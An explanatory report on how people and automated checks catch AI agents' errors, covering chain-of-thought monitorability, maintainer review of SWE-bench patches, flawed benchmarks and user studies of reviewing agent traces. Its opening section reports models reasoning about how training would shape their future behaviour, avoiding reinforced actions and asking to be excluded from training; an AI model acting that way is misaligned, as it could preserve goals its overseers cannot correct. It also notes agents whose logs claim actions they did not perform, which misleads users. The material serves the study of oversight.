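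Written reasoning can be incomplete, and training pressure can make it less informative. *Monitoring Monitorability*, the paper behind these evaluations, warns that monitoring written reasoning may stop working if training procedures, data or scale change. In two of OpenAI's large training runs, reinforcement learning did not materially reduce monitorability. Those results are already dated, and GPT-6 Astra, from 2026, is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI has published most of the evaluations so that other developers can track changes in monitorability.

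Another model usually reads the reasoning, and people look at what it flags, because there is too much text for people to read it all. R1-Zero's training involved about 5.3 million attempts. At one minute each, a person working full time would need more than 40 years to read them, and many were far too long to read in a minute. Larger models generally make better monitors, and so do models that spend longer reasoning about what they read. These experiments do not show how well people find errors in an agent's trace.

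### What reading the reasoning revealed in 2026

A monitor usually looks for behaviour that somebody has described to it, but some striking discoveries in 2026 involved behaviour that researchers had not tried to produce. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) describes one example, which its authors found at the safety organisation Apollo Research while reviewing transcripts of standard tests. GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned about how its actions would affect future models, although the tests did not mention training or future models. For example, it sometimes considered that training might reinforce a bad action and make similar actions more likely later.

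Højmark and Newman call this *update-aware reasoning*. In their examples, GLM-5.3 seemed to believe that the goals it was protecting were the ones its developers intended. They warn that a model with harmful goals could use the same reasoning to behave well during training and keep those goals. The transcripts came from tests, so they do not show when the pattern began. Højmark and Newman think it developed during reinforcement learning and urge developers to search training records for it and publish what they find.

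OpenAI found the same kind of reasoning in an internal model during reinforcement learning. The model sometimes avoided behaviour that training could reinforce, and sometimes considered that risk but went ahead anyway. In some cases, it asked for its output to be left out of training or given a negative reward. A reviewer who saw only the model's actions could have noticed that it behaved well in a given case, but not that it was thinking about its own training.

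The reasoning can also be hard to interpret. Near the end of another round of reinforcement learning, the model's reasoning about tests and rewards was so elaborate in some scenarios that OpenAI's researchers struggled to tell whether it thought it was being tested.

Some failures appear only when people use a model for real work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model built for long tasks, which produced new kinds of failure that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, and added monitoring of whole runs before restoring limited access. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026), reasoning models search real conversations for unknown failures, using users' responses as clues. This could uncover errors that nobody thought to test for,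 but only if users react to them.

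## Code that passed automated tests and failed human review

Automated tests and expert reviewers often check the same code, so researchers can compare what each misses. A *patch* is a proposed change to a program's code. Developers usually submit one as a *pull request*, and a *maintainer*, one of the people who run the project, decides whether to merge it into the official version.

### How SWE-bench Verified grades a patch

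SWE-bench, a benchmark from 2023, takes its tasks from problems that people reported and developers later fixed in 12 open-source Python projects. An agent receives the report and the code as it stood before the fix. It edits the code, and a program then runs two sets of tests that the agent never sees, described in OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024). The first set fails on the old code and passes once the problem is fixed. The second set passes before and after the fix, so a failure there means the patch broke something that used to work. A patch counts as correct only if it passes every test in both sets.

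Some of the original tasks were unfair. In one, a test required the exact wording of a warning that the task description never mentioned. So OpenAI had 93 developers screen 1,699 tasks. Three developers judged each task, and OpenAI dropped it if any of them seriously objected. That removed 68.3% of the tasks, and SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 of the rest.

Automated tests miss whatever the people who wrote them did not think to check. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) examined patches from three coding tools and found that 7.8% counted as correct even though they failed the test suite written by the project's own developers. Among the patches that passed the benchmark, 29.6% behaved differently from the human fix in some cases. A difference isn't always a mistake, since a problem can have several reasonable solutions. Running the code also reveals little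 about whether the next developer will understand it.

### METR's blind review

In March 2026, Whitfill, Wu, Becker and Rush at METR published a study of how many of the patches that passed the tests a maintainer would merge. They recruited four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects: two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one from the documentation generator Sphinx, and one from the testing tool pytest. The maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 of the 500 tasks. The patches came from GPT-5 and four Claude models, the oldest from mid-2024. The maintainers either accepted each patch or requested changes and gave their main reason for doing so. In the main analysis, they judged only patches that had passed the tests, and METR counted all the others as rejected.

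The maintainers knew that some patches were human work but not which ones. This matters because many developers are stricter with code they know to be AI-written. Roy (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, surveyed 239 practitioners, and 61.1% said they required more evidence for such code. If they still had doubts about a patch, 19.4% would block human work and 43.9% would block AI work. METR acknowledges that a maintainer could sometimes have guessed the source from the style.

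Reviewers also turn down good code. To measure how often, METR included 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. Each model's result is therefore a share of that baseline:

adjusted score = share of patches accepted / 0.68.

In METR's example, a model with 34% of its patches accepted gets an adjusted score of 50%. The test scores need no adjustment because all the human patches pass the tests.

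On average, the adjusted score was 24.2 percentage points below the test score (standard error 2.7), compared with 34.9 points without the adjustment. Together, the gaps imply that about 58% of the AI patches passed the tests and that the maintainers would have merged about 23%, or 33% after adjustment. By this calculation, they would have refused about four in ten passing patches after allowing for their usual strictness. METR puts the share at "roughly half" in its summary.

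The baseline comes from only 47 patches, so the maintainers' true acceptance rate for merged human work could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%, and METR's error estimates don't include this uncertainty. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the human patches, which would make the baseline too high and overstate the gap. But even with a baseline of 54%, about 15 points of the gap would remain.

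### Style complaints and real defects

METR ranked the reasons for rejection from mildest to most serious: poor code quality, no documented reason (a few rejections), damage to other code, and failure to fix the reported problem. It ranked failing the automated tests as worse than any of these.

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of poor-quality code from a task in which the agent had to send all of a program's warnings through one new function. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 sent only the first line through the function and wrote the rest directly to the error output. Users see the same text either way, but if a developer later changes the function to save warnings in a file, only the first line of each multi-line warning will be saved there.

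A patch can fix the reported problem but break other code. Suppose a travel program shows the wrong arrival date for flights across the date line, and a patch corrects the date function. The billing code uses the same function and now charges customers on the wrong day. If no test covers billing, the patch still passes.

A patch can also fail because it repairs only the case in the bug report. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) describes bugs that exist in two parallel parts of a program but are reported in only one. In the travel program, a patch might correct outbound flights and leave return flights wrong.

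Of the reasons for rejection, only damage to other code and failure to fix the problem are clearly errors that the tests missed. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* quotes METR as attributing "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections to basic functional errors. In LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* (2026), Simon Ritter of the software company Azul points out that maintainers rarely cited damage to other code, and that good style is partly a matter of opinion.

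The types of failure also varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing patches failed to fix the problem. Claude 4 Opus replaced many of the test failures with patches whose only fault was poor quality, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet's improvement was mostly in quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on quality than the Claude models.

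The maintainers also estimated how close each patch was to something they would merge. When METR counted every patch rated above 80% as a success, the unadjusted gap shrank from 34.9 to 23.8 points, so objections over finishing touches seem to explain about a third of that gap. The rest includes serious quality problems as well as bugs, so the 24.2-point figure measures disagreement between tests and maintainers, not the number of bugs.

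In METR's *Research Update* (2025), a smaller study of larger tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the human-written tests on 38% of attempts. METR staff reviewed 15 of its patches and judged that none was ready to merge, including four that had passed the tests. One of those four lacked core functionality, and all four came with inadequate tests of their own. The reviewers estimated that fixing a passing patch would take 26 minutes on average, about a third of the time the original developers had needed for the whole task.

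### How far the result holds

The agents had one attempt at each task, while human developers usually revise their work after a reviewer comments. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models couldn't meet the maintainers' standards, and it thinks better instructions could solve many of the quality problems. The maintainers reviewed the patches without continuous integration (tools that automatically run tests and style checks on each submission), but they knew the patches had passed a set of tests. They also waived the usual rule that a patch must include tests, which favoured the AI.

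The size of the gap varies, but it appears in every version of the analysis. The evidence that it is growing is much weaker:

| Patches compared | Gap in points (standard error) | Growth of the gap in points per year (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| All, adjusted to the baseline | 24.2 (2.7) | 9.6 (5.5) |
| All, unadjusted | 34.9 (2.2) | 15.5 (4.6) |
| Only from models that led the field at release, adjusted | 20.6 (3.0) | 4.1 (12.1) |
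| scikit-learn, adjusted | 18.3 (4.6) | −12.1 (10.0) |
| Sphinx, adjusted | 23.3 (4.1) | 21.4 (7.6) |
| pytest, adjusted | 43.1 (5.2) | 23.7 (10.5) |

One person reviewed all the pytest patches and another reviewed all the Sphinx patches, so the differences between projects may partly reflect how strict each reviewer was.

The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is more than a year old. According to The Decoder, Becker, one of the researchers, has cautioned that AI is improving fast enough to close even large gaps quickly. Nobody seems to have repeated the blind review with models from 2026. The closest follow-up is FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. Open-source maintainers write its tasks and decide which faults would stop them from merging a patch. A patch with any of these faults scores zero, and the rest are scored on quality. Cognition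 reports that in October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% on the second version and GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8%.

These scores show that strong models still often miss maintainers' written standards. They don't show whether METR's gap has narrowed, because the tasks are harder, and programs and language models grade them. The scores also mix style with correctness. In the earlier example, the half-converted warnings were enough for a score of zero.

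### When the tests themselves are wrong

Tests can also fail correct code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports on a review of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions, so a correct patch that uses another name fails. Another task describes one of three bugs in a mathematical function, but its tests require fixes for all three.

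The 138 tasks were not a random sample, but the faulty ones alone make up about 16% of the whole benchmark. Epoch AI, a research organisation, had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% of the benchmark's tasks were flawed. OpenAI also found that every leading model it tested could reproduce the solution or exact details of some tasks, presumably from training data. It stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

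Faults like these could make METR's gap look too large, because METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. It checked this assumption on 27 tasks and found one where the tests failed a valid patch. Correcting for that rate made little difference, but the sample was small and not random. Tests that wrongly fail valid patches also cannot explain why maintainers rejected patches that passed.

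OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement benchmark, and later audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an automated filter that read the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as suspicious. AI agents then investigated those tasks, and a researcher made the final decision on each, judging 200 to be broken. Engineers also reviewed the 286 tasks, with five engineers on each, and judged 249 to be broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken and has withdrawn its recommendation. The best models had passed 80.3% of the tasks, which is more than the share that are sound, so they must have passed some broken ones.

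The engineers and the agents differed most over tests that check too little, a fault that lets bad patches through. The engineers applied this label to 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents to 4.1%. The engineers could consult the automated analysis after forming their own view, so these figures don't cleanly compare people with AI. AI narrowed the set of tasks to review and people found more faults within that set, but neither group examined the tasks that the filter had excluded.

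### Why the study leaves visible steps untested

*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that coding agents can replace human inspection. It calls SWE-bench the most direct evidence of their ability, where scores rose from under 2% to over 70% in about two years. METR's study weakens that evidence, since maintainers would have refused many of the patches that count toward such scores. But the study compared human reviewers with fixed tests, so an AI reviewer might have caught the same faults. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) evaluates AI reviewers by turning human reviewers' objections into tests, having an agent revise the code on an AI reviewer's advice, and checking whether the new version passes. This method covers only objections that a test can express, which probably excludes many complaints about quality.

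Human reviewers can also approve patches that don't achieve their purpose. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) measured 30 merged patches in which agents had tried to make software faster, and 9 of them brought no significant gain or made it slower. In 17 of 28 cases, the tests that came with the patch also passed on the old code, so they could not show that anything had improved. METR's study has no catch rate because nobody knows how many faults remained in the patches that the maintainers accepted.

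The study is good evidence that human review finds errors that automated grading misses. Many of the maintainers' objections concerned ordinary matters such as a project's conventions, so it is better evidence about what tests leave out than about rare situations. It provides no evidence on whether to show people an agent's intermediate steps or stop the agent more often, because the maintainers saw only finished patches, without the plans, commands or reasoning behind them. A trace might have shown them that the agent never opened the code for return flights, or it might only have given them more to read. To find out, researchers would have to give the same patches to two groups of reviewers and show the trace to only one.

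## Whether people find errors by reading an agent's steps

Researchers at Microsoft have come close to running this test with Magentic-UI, an open-source prototype agent they built to study how people supervise agents. It browses the web, runs code and works with files.

### What Magentic-UI shows its users

Suppose a family asks Magentic-UI how much they would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium if they visit four times a year. The agent first writes a plan in plain language, which the user can edit and must accept. It then works in a browser that the user can watch live and take over at any time. A text log beside the browser describes each action and collapses each finished step into a short summary. The user can also look back through screenshots. The agent asks for approval before actions that might be irreversible, and it gives a final answer at the end of the run.

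*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) tested how much a helper could improve an agent's accuracy. By itself, the agent correctly answered 30.3% of 162 questions that required browsing, reading files or running code. The figure rose to 51.9% when a second language model played the user, with access to a human-written solution plan for each question. The agent asked for help in only 10% of the tasks, but in 18% it produced no answer and the simulated user supplied one. The gain shows that a well-informed helper is valuable, but it gives little evidence about whether people can spot errors, because the simulated user had the solution plans.

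### A guessed ticket price and a missing side dish

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies in which people looked for errors in Magentic-UI's work. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company with some experience with agents.

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once: adding a Hawaiian pizza to a restaurant cart, saving all the tuna appetisers on a recipe site to a file, and answering the aquarium question for two adults and two children. They could watch, interrupt and correct the agent, but one of nine completed pizza orders, five of ten recipe lists and ten of twelve aquarium answers were still wrong.

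The agent's most common error in the aquarium task was guessing the youth price, which it did in six attempts after failing to find it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them arrived at the correct answer. The aquarium charges different prices on different days, and people disagreed about whether to use the average, the highest or the weekend price. The price also depends on whether the family lives in Washington State, and the agent assumed they did not. Two participants noticed that assumption, one because the agent asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right time.

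In the pizza error, the log itself was wrong. One participant wanted garlic puffs and fries with the pizza. According to the log, the agent had added all three items, and the participant believed it, but the cart in the browser held only two. The participant could not have discovered that an item was missing by reading the log more carefully, only by comparing it with the cart.

Some people noticed a problem but accepted it. One saw that the agent was taking aquarium prices from somewhere other than the official website, said that this "kinda defeats the point", and decided to trust it anyway. Others found the logs and screenshots long and repetitive, and several checked only the final answer. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) reports similar problems among 31 users of commercial agents. Many who used OpenAI's Operator did not notice its errors as they happened, and people complained that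 dense, uniform logs made the important moments hard to find.

### Three ways to display a finished run

For their second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues made three shorter displays by hand. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. A citation display explained the answer in a paragraph whose phrases linked to screenshots. A specification listed the requirements for a correct answer and the assumptions the agent had made. Participants imagined that they had given the agent a task and come back to a finished answer, then judged whether it was correct. They could also see the full trace with every display.

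| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% (9 of 23) | 92% (11 of 12) | 6.5 minutes |
| Citations | 52% (12 of 23) | 83% (10 of 12) | 6.5 minutes |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% (15 of 23) | 100% (12 of 12) | 8.7 minutes |

The counts in brackets are calculated from the published percentages. The best and worst displays differ by only six judgements on wrong answers. Each display also had its own three questions, two with wrong answers and one with a right answer, so one unusually hard question could explain much of the gap. For some questions, the researchers also accepted "insufficient information" as a correct judgement. The ranking is only a reasonable guess about which display works best.

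When participants explained why they had accepted a wrong answer, they most often said that the agent's process seemed sensible. One wrote that "the overall process looks quite reasonable" and that they could have followed a similar one.

A flowchart of the Auckland trip would show the agent finding a flight, reserving a room for the arrival date, and booking a ride and a dinner for the same day. A careful traveller would do the same, so a reader who asks "would I have done it this way?" will answer yes and miss the mistake, which is the date inside one of the boxes. The reader has checked the plan but not how the agent carried it out.

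Evidence can mislead people in the same way. One participant accepted a wrong answer because the display showed evidence for every criterion they could think of. Others thought they had checked thoroughly but had not opened all the screenshots.

A list of requirements gives the reader narrower questions. For example, a person can compare "The room is reserved from the day she lands" with the flight confirmation. A stated assumption, such as "she lands the day after she leaves", is even more useful because it may not appear in a log of actions. A log can show that the agent clicked on Friday without showing that it decided Friday was the right day. Participants liked seeing which other options the agent could have taken and which information it had failed to find, and two of them used the assumptions to find errors.

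With the list, people took about two minutes longer per answer and went back to the full trace eight times, compared with four times for the flowchart and twice for the citations. One person said the context felt "very torn apart". Some of the higher accuracy may have come from this extra reading. The list could also repeat the agent's mistakes, because the researchers marked a requirement as met whenever the trace claimed it was.

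### Faster checking and misplaced confidence

The third study made a fairer comparison. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built an interface that linked requirements and assumptions to highlighted passages in the trace, and compared it with the ordinary Magentic-UI trace. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers from an agent running on GPT-5, four with each interface. Half the answers were wrong. The researchers balanced the order and pairing of tasks and interfaces across participants.

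They report differences as *Hedges' g*, which expresses the gap between two averages in units of the typical spread of the scores:

*g* = *c* × (mean with new interface − mean with old interface) / standard deviation.

The factor *c* is slightly below 1 and corrects for small samples. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. For example, people who wrongly accepted an answer rated their confidence at 3.64 out of 7 with the old interface and 4.82 with the new one. The difference of 1.18 is about 0.88 standard deviations, which the correction reduces to 0.85.

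| Measure | Ordinary trace | New interface | Hedges' *g* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to identify a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 |
| Accuracy on all answers | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 |
| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 |

The time saving in the table applies only when people correctly identified a wrong answer. Across all answers, the saving was 12 seconds (*g* = −0.29). The accuracy gain amounts to two more correct judgements out of 48. Based on the paper's averages, participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers (54%) with the ordinary trace and the same number with the new interface, so the entire gain came from rejecting fewer right answers by mistake.

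All these estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence intervals for time and accuracy include zero, and the interval for misplaced confidence runs from about zero to 1.88. That last comparison is based on 11 missed errors with each interface. Participants could also search the web, and many did the task themselves, which may have hidden a difference between the interfaces.

Still, the rise in confidence is worrying because it happened when people were wrong. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green check marks beside the requirements contributed to it. The list was supposed to prompt people to check the results, but one participant found that the planning steps, requirements and assumptions all made sense and concluded that the results were correct.

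### Answers with and without a trace

None of these studies had a group that saw no trace, so they cannot show how many errors people would have caught from the answer alone. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) included such a group in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, but they used exam problems instead of agents' tasks. They recruited high-school graduates who knew some science and mathematics but would struggle to solve the problems, and assigned 25 to each of five groups. Everyone judged eight AI answers, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement.

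In a study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw only a model's answer accepted 61% of correct answers, while those who also saw the reasoning trace, from DeepSeek-R1, accepted 76%. The reported accuracies imply that people rejected about 47% of wrong answers without the trace and 45% with it. These figures suggest that the trace made people more likely to accept correct answers but didn't help them reject wrong ones. Palod and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion, that traces persuade people whether or not the answer is correct.

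Another group saw arguments for and against each answer, and rejected about 53% of the wrong answers. Each group made roughly 100 judgements of wrong answers, so that difference could be chance. But it fits the result with assumptions, since both displays give people a reason to doubt the answer.

*Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) cites an argument by Fok and Weld that explanations rarely improve the decisions people make with AI because they don't help people verify the AI's answer. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested a display that matched each claim in an AI answer about research papers with its evidence. The 26 participants trusted the model less, but did not significantly change how much they relied on its answers.

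### What biologists found in an agent's steps

Expert readers with a clear standard can do better. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report for the research institute Data & Society, describes fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests AI agents on ordinary research tasks. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It was supposed to calculate an average for each fly, then average those results across the group.

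The agent's numbers fell within the permitted margin, so it passed the automated check. When the scientists reviewed its method, they found it had used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed. The lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong". With a less typical fly, this shortcut would have given a wrong number.

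This case resembles the hotel bill with two cancelling errors, but it happened in real work. Reading the steps exposed an error that checking the output could not. The readers knew the laboratory's rule, which is to calculate per fly and then average, and could compare the agent's procedure with it. The people in the Magentic-UI studies mostly had only their own sense of what seemed reasonable.

A second task shows how a small, well-chosen display can help people find errors. An agent had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was in the air. The lead researcher plotted the positions of the left and right front legs over two seconds. A walking fly alternates these legs, so if the two lines didn't alternate, he could see at a glance, without reading any code, that something had already gone wrong.

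Some errors don't show in the plot. The first item in a list is numbered 0 in the programming language Python but 1 in MATLAB, which is also used for data analysis. An agent that moves data between them without allowing for this can attach every label to the wrong video frame. The code still runs, the lines still alternate and the graph looks plausible, so a person will find the error only if they think to check how the frames line up.

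Passi and Singh argue that to supervise an agent, people must know what it can and cannot do, see its actions, have control over it and be able to intervene in time. In the systems they observed, builders tended to provide ways to intervene, such as approval prompts, but to neglect helping people understand the agent and observe its actions. A long log doesn't make up for this neglect. They cite a study in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. They describe detailed cases from their fieldwork in one laboratory but don't count the errors that reviewers missed.

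### Whether taking part helps more than watching

People might notice more if they worked through the steps with the agent instead of reading about them afterwards. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea with Pista, an add-in for Microsoft Excel. Most of the team are at the University of Southern California, and one co-author works at Microsoft.

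Before starting, Pista lists decisions the user may want to make, such as how to treat missing values. Whenever it changes data or formulas, or makes a choice that affects later steps, it pauses, explains what it did, and shows the formula and the cells involved. The user can ask questions, correct only that step, or try an alternative and compare the results. If one formula fills 500 cells, the user has one formula to check.

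Sabouri and colleagues tried an early version of Pista with eight people, then had 16 others complete one financial task with Pista and another with a version that made its changes directly and then summarised them. Participants met 53% of the task requirements with Pista and 50% without it. They found an average of 2.12 problems per session with Pista, including problems that the tool itself pointed out, and 1.75 without it. With Pista, they also gave fuller explanations of what the agent had done and felt more in control.

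The paper's strongest claim is that taking part exposed errors that a later review would have missed. The evidence is largely what participants said. One described a formatting decision they would not have thought to check, and five said the list of decisions had revealed discrepancies. That list resembles the assumptions in the Magentic-UI study, so the benefit may have come from the list's contents rather than from working step by step. The experiment can't separate the two, because the comparison version had neither the pauses nor the detailed steps. To isolate the effect of taking part, some participants would have to review the same steps after the agent had finished.

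Taking part can also make people less careful. One participant trusted Pista more and "didn't feel the need to be as thorough". *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports a similar problem in a study of 248 people who worked with agents on six simulated everyday tasks, including booking flights and paying credit card bills. People who took part in planning and execution could repair imperfect plans and fix errors, which improved results. But taking part did not make them better at judging when to trust the outcome, and plausible plans still misled them. In some tasks, their changes made a good plan worse.

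In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short Python tasks to complete with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, an error that passed the available tests. Participants could read and edit the code, run it with their own examples and question the agent. The instructions warned them that the tests covered only basic functions.

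They fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results, a catch rate of 39%. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each attempt got:

| Stage reached | Number of attempts |
|---|---|
| All attempts with a silent defect | 71 |
| Made some check beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk related to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
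| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two defects in a different way. In one task, the program had to add up a member's charges, but the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not reveal this, but testing one charge with an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. Many participants did a lot of checking that could not have exposed the error. In five attempts, the participant misread evidence that was on the screen.

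For 34 of the 43 missed defects, the confidence rating was 4 or 5 out of 5. Developers in real projects also seem prone to misplaced confidence. In interviews with 17 of them, *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that some treated test results as guarantees that an agent's code was correct.

People did something extra in 65 of the 71 attempts, so taking part was not enough for success. Success depended more on working out what might be wrong and finding evidence about that point. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners 17%, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Attempts that caught the defect took 10.8 minutes on average, compared with 5.8 for those that missed it, and included more time without typing, perhaps because people were reading or thinking.

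After the first three tasks, participants learned how well their solutions had done. The catch rate then rose from 28% to 51%, although participants were no more likely to make extra checks. Their checks were better targeted, and they understood the results more often. Practice may account for some of the gain. The rate also varied from 8% to 75% between tasks, and the researchers had planted the defects in short programs, so the 39% catch rate is not a reliable estimate for ordinary work.

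An obvious failure also seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, but 1 of 11 when one task with correct code came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

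## How often an agent should stop to be checked

If an agent has already built ten more steps on an error, the user loses time even if they recognise the error at once. Checking after every step avoids that loss but also takes time. Zhou and colleagues treat this as a scheduling problem, choosing after which steps the user should check the agent's work so that the whole task takes as little time as possible.

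### How eight people looked for an agent's mistakes

Their first study was small. Eight people used existing agents for five tasks: booking travel, filling an online cart with pizza ingredients, turning scanned invoices into a spreadsheet, editing an image, and cooking soup in the video game *Overcooked*. They checked every step of the first task and only the end result of the other four, thinking aloud as they went. Most of them followed the same cycle, whatever the task or agent:

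1. *Confirm.* They compared the final screen with the result they wanted.
2. *Diagnose.* If it looked wrong, they skimmed the whole history, then went through it from the beginning to find the first wrong step.
3. *Correct.* They told the agent how to fix the mistake.
4. *Redo.* They waited while the agent repeated the work from that step onwards.

The agents' most frequent error was to list one action and perform another. In the travel task, for example, an agent listed a click on 4 July as the start date, but the screenshot showed 9 July. Seven of the eight participants disliked checking only at the end. But one participant said that if every step needed a check, "I'd rather do it myself".

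Participants failed to identify an error in five of the 40 trials, the paper's only count of missed errors. Two of the five were debatable, because the agent had picked a hotel that cost slightly more but had better transport links. In the other three, all in *Overcooked*, participants saw that the result was wrong but could not find the first mistake. The agent had carried on after that mistake, and participants had expected it to correct itself.

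### A formula for the expected time

Zhou and colleagues turn this cycle into a formula. They assume that every step is clearly right or wrong and succeeds with a known probability, and that one error spoils all the steps after it. If a check reveals an error, the user goes back to the last verified step and inspects the steps after it in order until he or she finds the first wrong one.

Suppose the user has verified everything up to step *i*, and the next check comes after step *j*. The expected time to finish the task is

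*T*(*i*, *j*) = *C* + *P* × *V*(*j*) + Σ *Q*ₘ × [*D*ₘ + *F*ₘ + *R*ₘ + *V*(*m* − 1)],

where the sum covers every step *m* from *i* + 1 to *j*. The terms are:

- *C* is the time to confirm whether the work is right after step *j*. The user spends it whether or not there is an error.
- *P* is the chance that every step since the last check succeeded, which is the product of their individual probabilities.
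- *V*(*j*) is the expected time from a verified step *j* to the end, if all later checks come at the best places.
- *Q*ₘ is the chance that step *m* was the first to fail. It equals the chance that the steps between the last check and *m* all succeeded, multiplied by the chance that *m* failed.
- *D*ₘ is the time to inspect the steps from *i* + 1 to *m*, one at a time.
- *F*ₘ is the time to tell the agent what went wrong.
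- *R*ₘ is the time the agent needs to redo steps *m* to *j*.
- *V*(*m* − 1) is the expected time from the last correct step to the end. The user has to count it again because the redone steps can fail too.

The formula leaves out the agent's first pass through the steps, which takes the same time under any schedule.

A program finds the best schedule by working backwards. There is always a check after the last step, so from the second-to-last step there is only one option, which the program evaluates. From the step before that, it uses this result to compare two options. It continues back to the start, storing the best next checkpoint for every position. If a failed check sends the user back to an earlier step, the program looks up the next checkpoint from there. It needs to recalculate only if the agent changes its plan.

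The program omits the correction time, *F*ₘ, because it adds the same expected amount to every schedule. Each error needs correcting once, no matter when the user finds it.

### A plan with two steps

Suppose an agent reserves a hotel room and then books a ride for the date on the reservation. The agent gets each step right 80% of the time, and confirming, inspecting or redoing one step takes one unit of time.

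Working backwards, start with the case where the user has already verified the room. Let *x* be the expected time from there. The user confirms the ride, and there is a 20% chance of having to inspect it, wait for the agent to redo it, and face the same situation again:

*x* = 1 + 0.2 × (1 + 1 + *x*), so *x* = 1.4 / 0.8 = 1.75.

Now let *y* be the expected time with a single check at the end. There is a 64% chance that both steps are right. There is a 20% chance that the room is wrong, in which case the user inspects one step, the agent redoes two, and everything starts again. In the remaining 16% of cases only the ride is wrong, so the user inspects two steps, the agent redoes one, and the task continues from the verified room:

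*y* = 1 + 0.2 × (1 + 2 + *y*) + 0.16 × (2 + 1 + 1.75), so *y* = 2.36 / 0.8 = 2.95.

With a check after each step, the expected time *z* is

*z* = 1 + 0.8 × 1.75 + 0.2 × (1 + 1 + *z*), so *z* = 2.8 / 0.8 = 3.5.

A single check is faster. At 50% reliability, *x* rises to 4 and the order reverses:

*y* = 1 + 0.5 × (3 + *y*) + 0.25 × (3 + 4), so *y* = 8.5.

*z* = 1 + 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × (2 + *z*), so *z* = 8.

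The two schedules take the same amount of time at a reliability of about 62%. At 80% reliability, checking each step would be faster if redoing a step took more than 3.2 times as long as confirming one and the other times stayed the same.

### Where the checks should go in longer plans

Zhou and colleagues simulated a 16-step image-editing task to see how the best schedule of checks changes. When each step was at most 70% reliable, the best schedule had a check after nearly every step. The number of checks fell quickly as reliability rose above 80%, and at 99% only the final check remained. When four steps in the middle were less reliable than the rest, the checks clustered there. When confirming a step took longer towards the end of the task, the later checks were further apart.

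They also compared the program's schedules with checks at random points, using the settings of their main experiment. Very few checks led to a lot of repeated work, while very many took too much time to run. The program's schedule was only slightly faster than the best random one, which had about the same number of checks. When steps are equally reliable, getting the number of checks roughly right therefore seems to matter more than choosing exactly where to put them.

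Even if the agent gets each step right 99% of the time, about 15% of 16-step runs would contain a mistake. The program would leave all of these mistakes to one check at the end, which saves time if the user always notices the mistake and the agent can always redo the work.

The program also needs an estimate of each step's reliability. Zhou and colleagues suggest starting from benchmark results and updating the estimate after each success or failure. This works for failures that happen often enough to show up in the record. An agent that has reserved thousands of rooms correctly would have a high estimate for that step, even when the traveler's flight crosses the date line.

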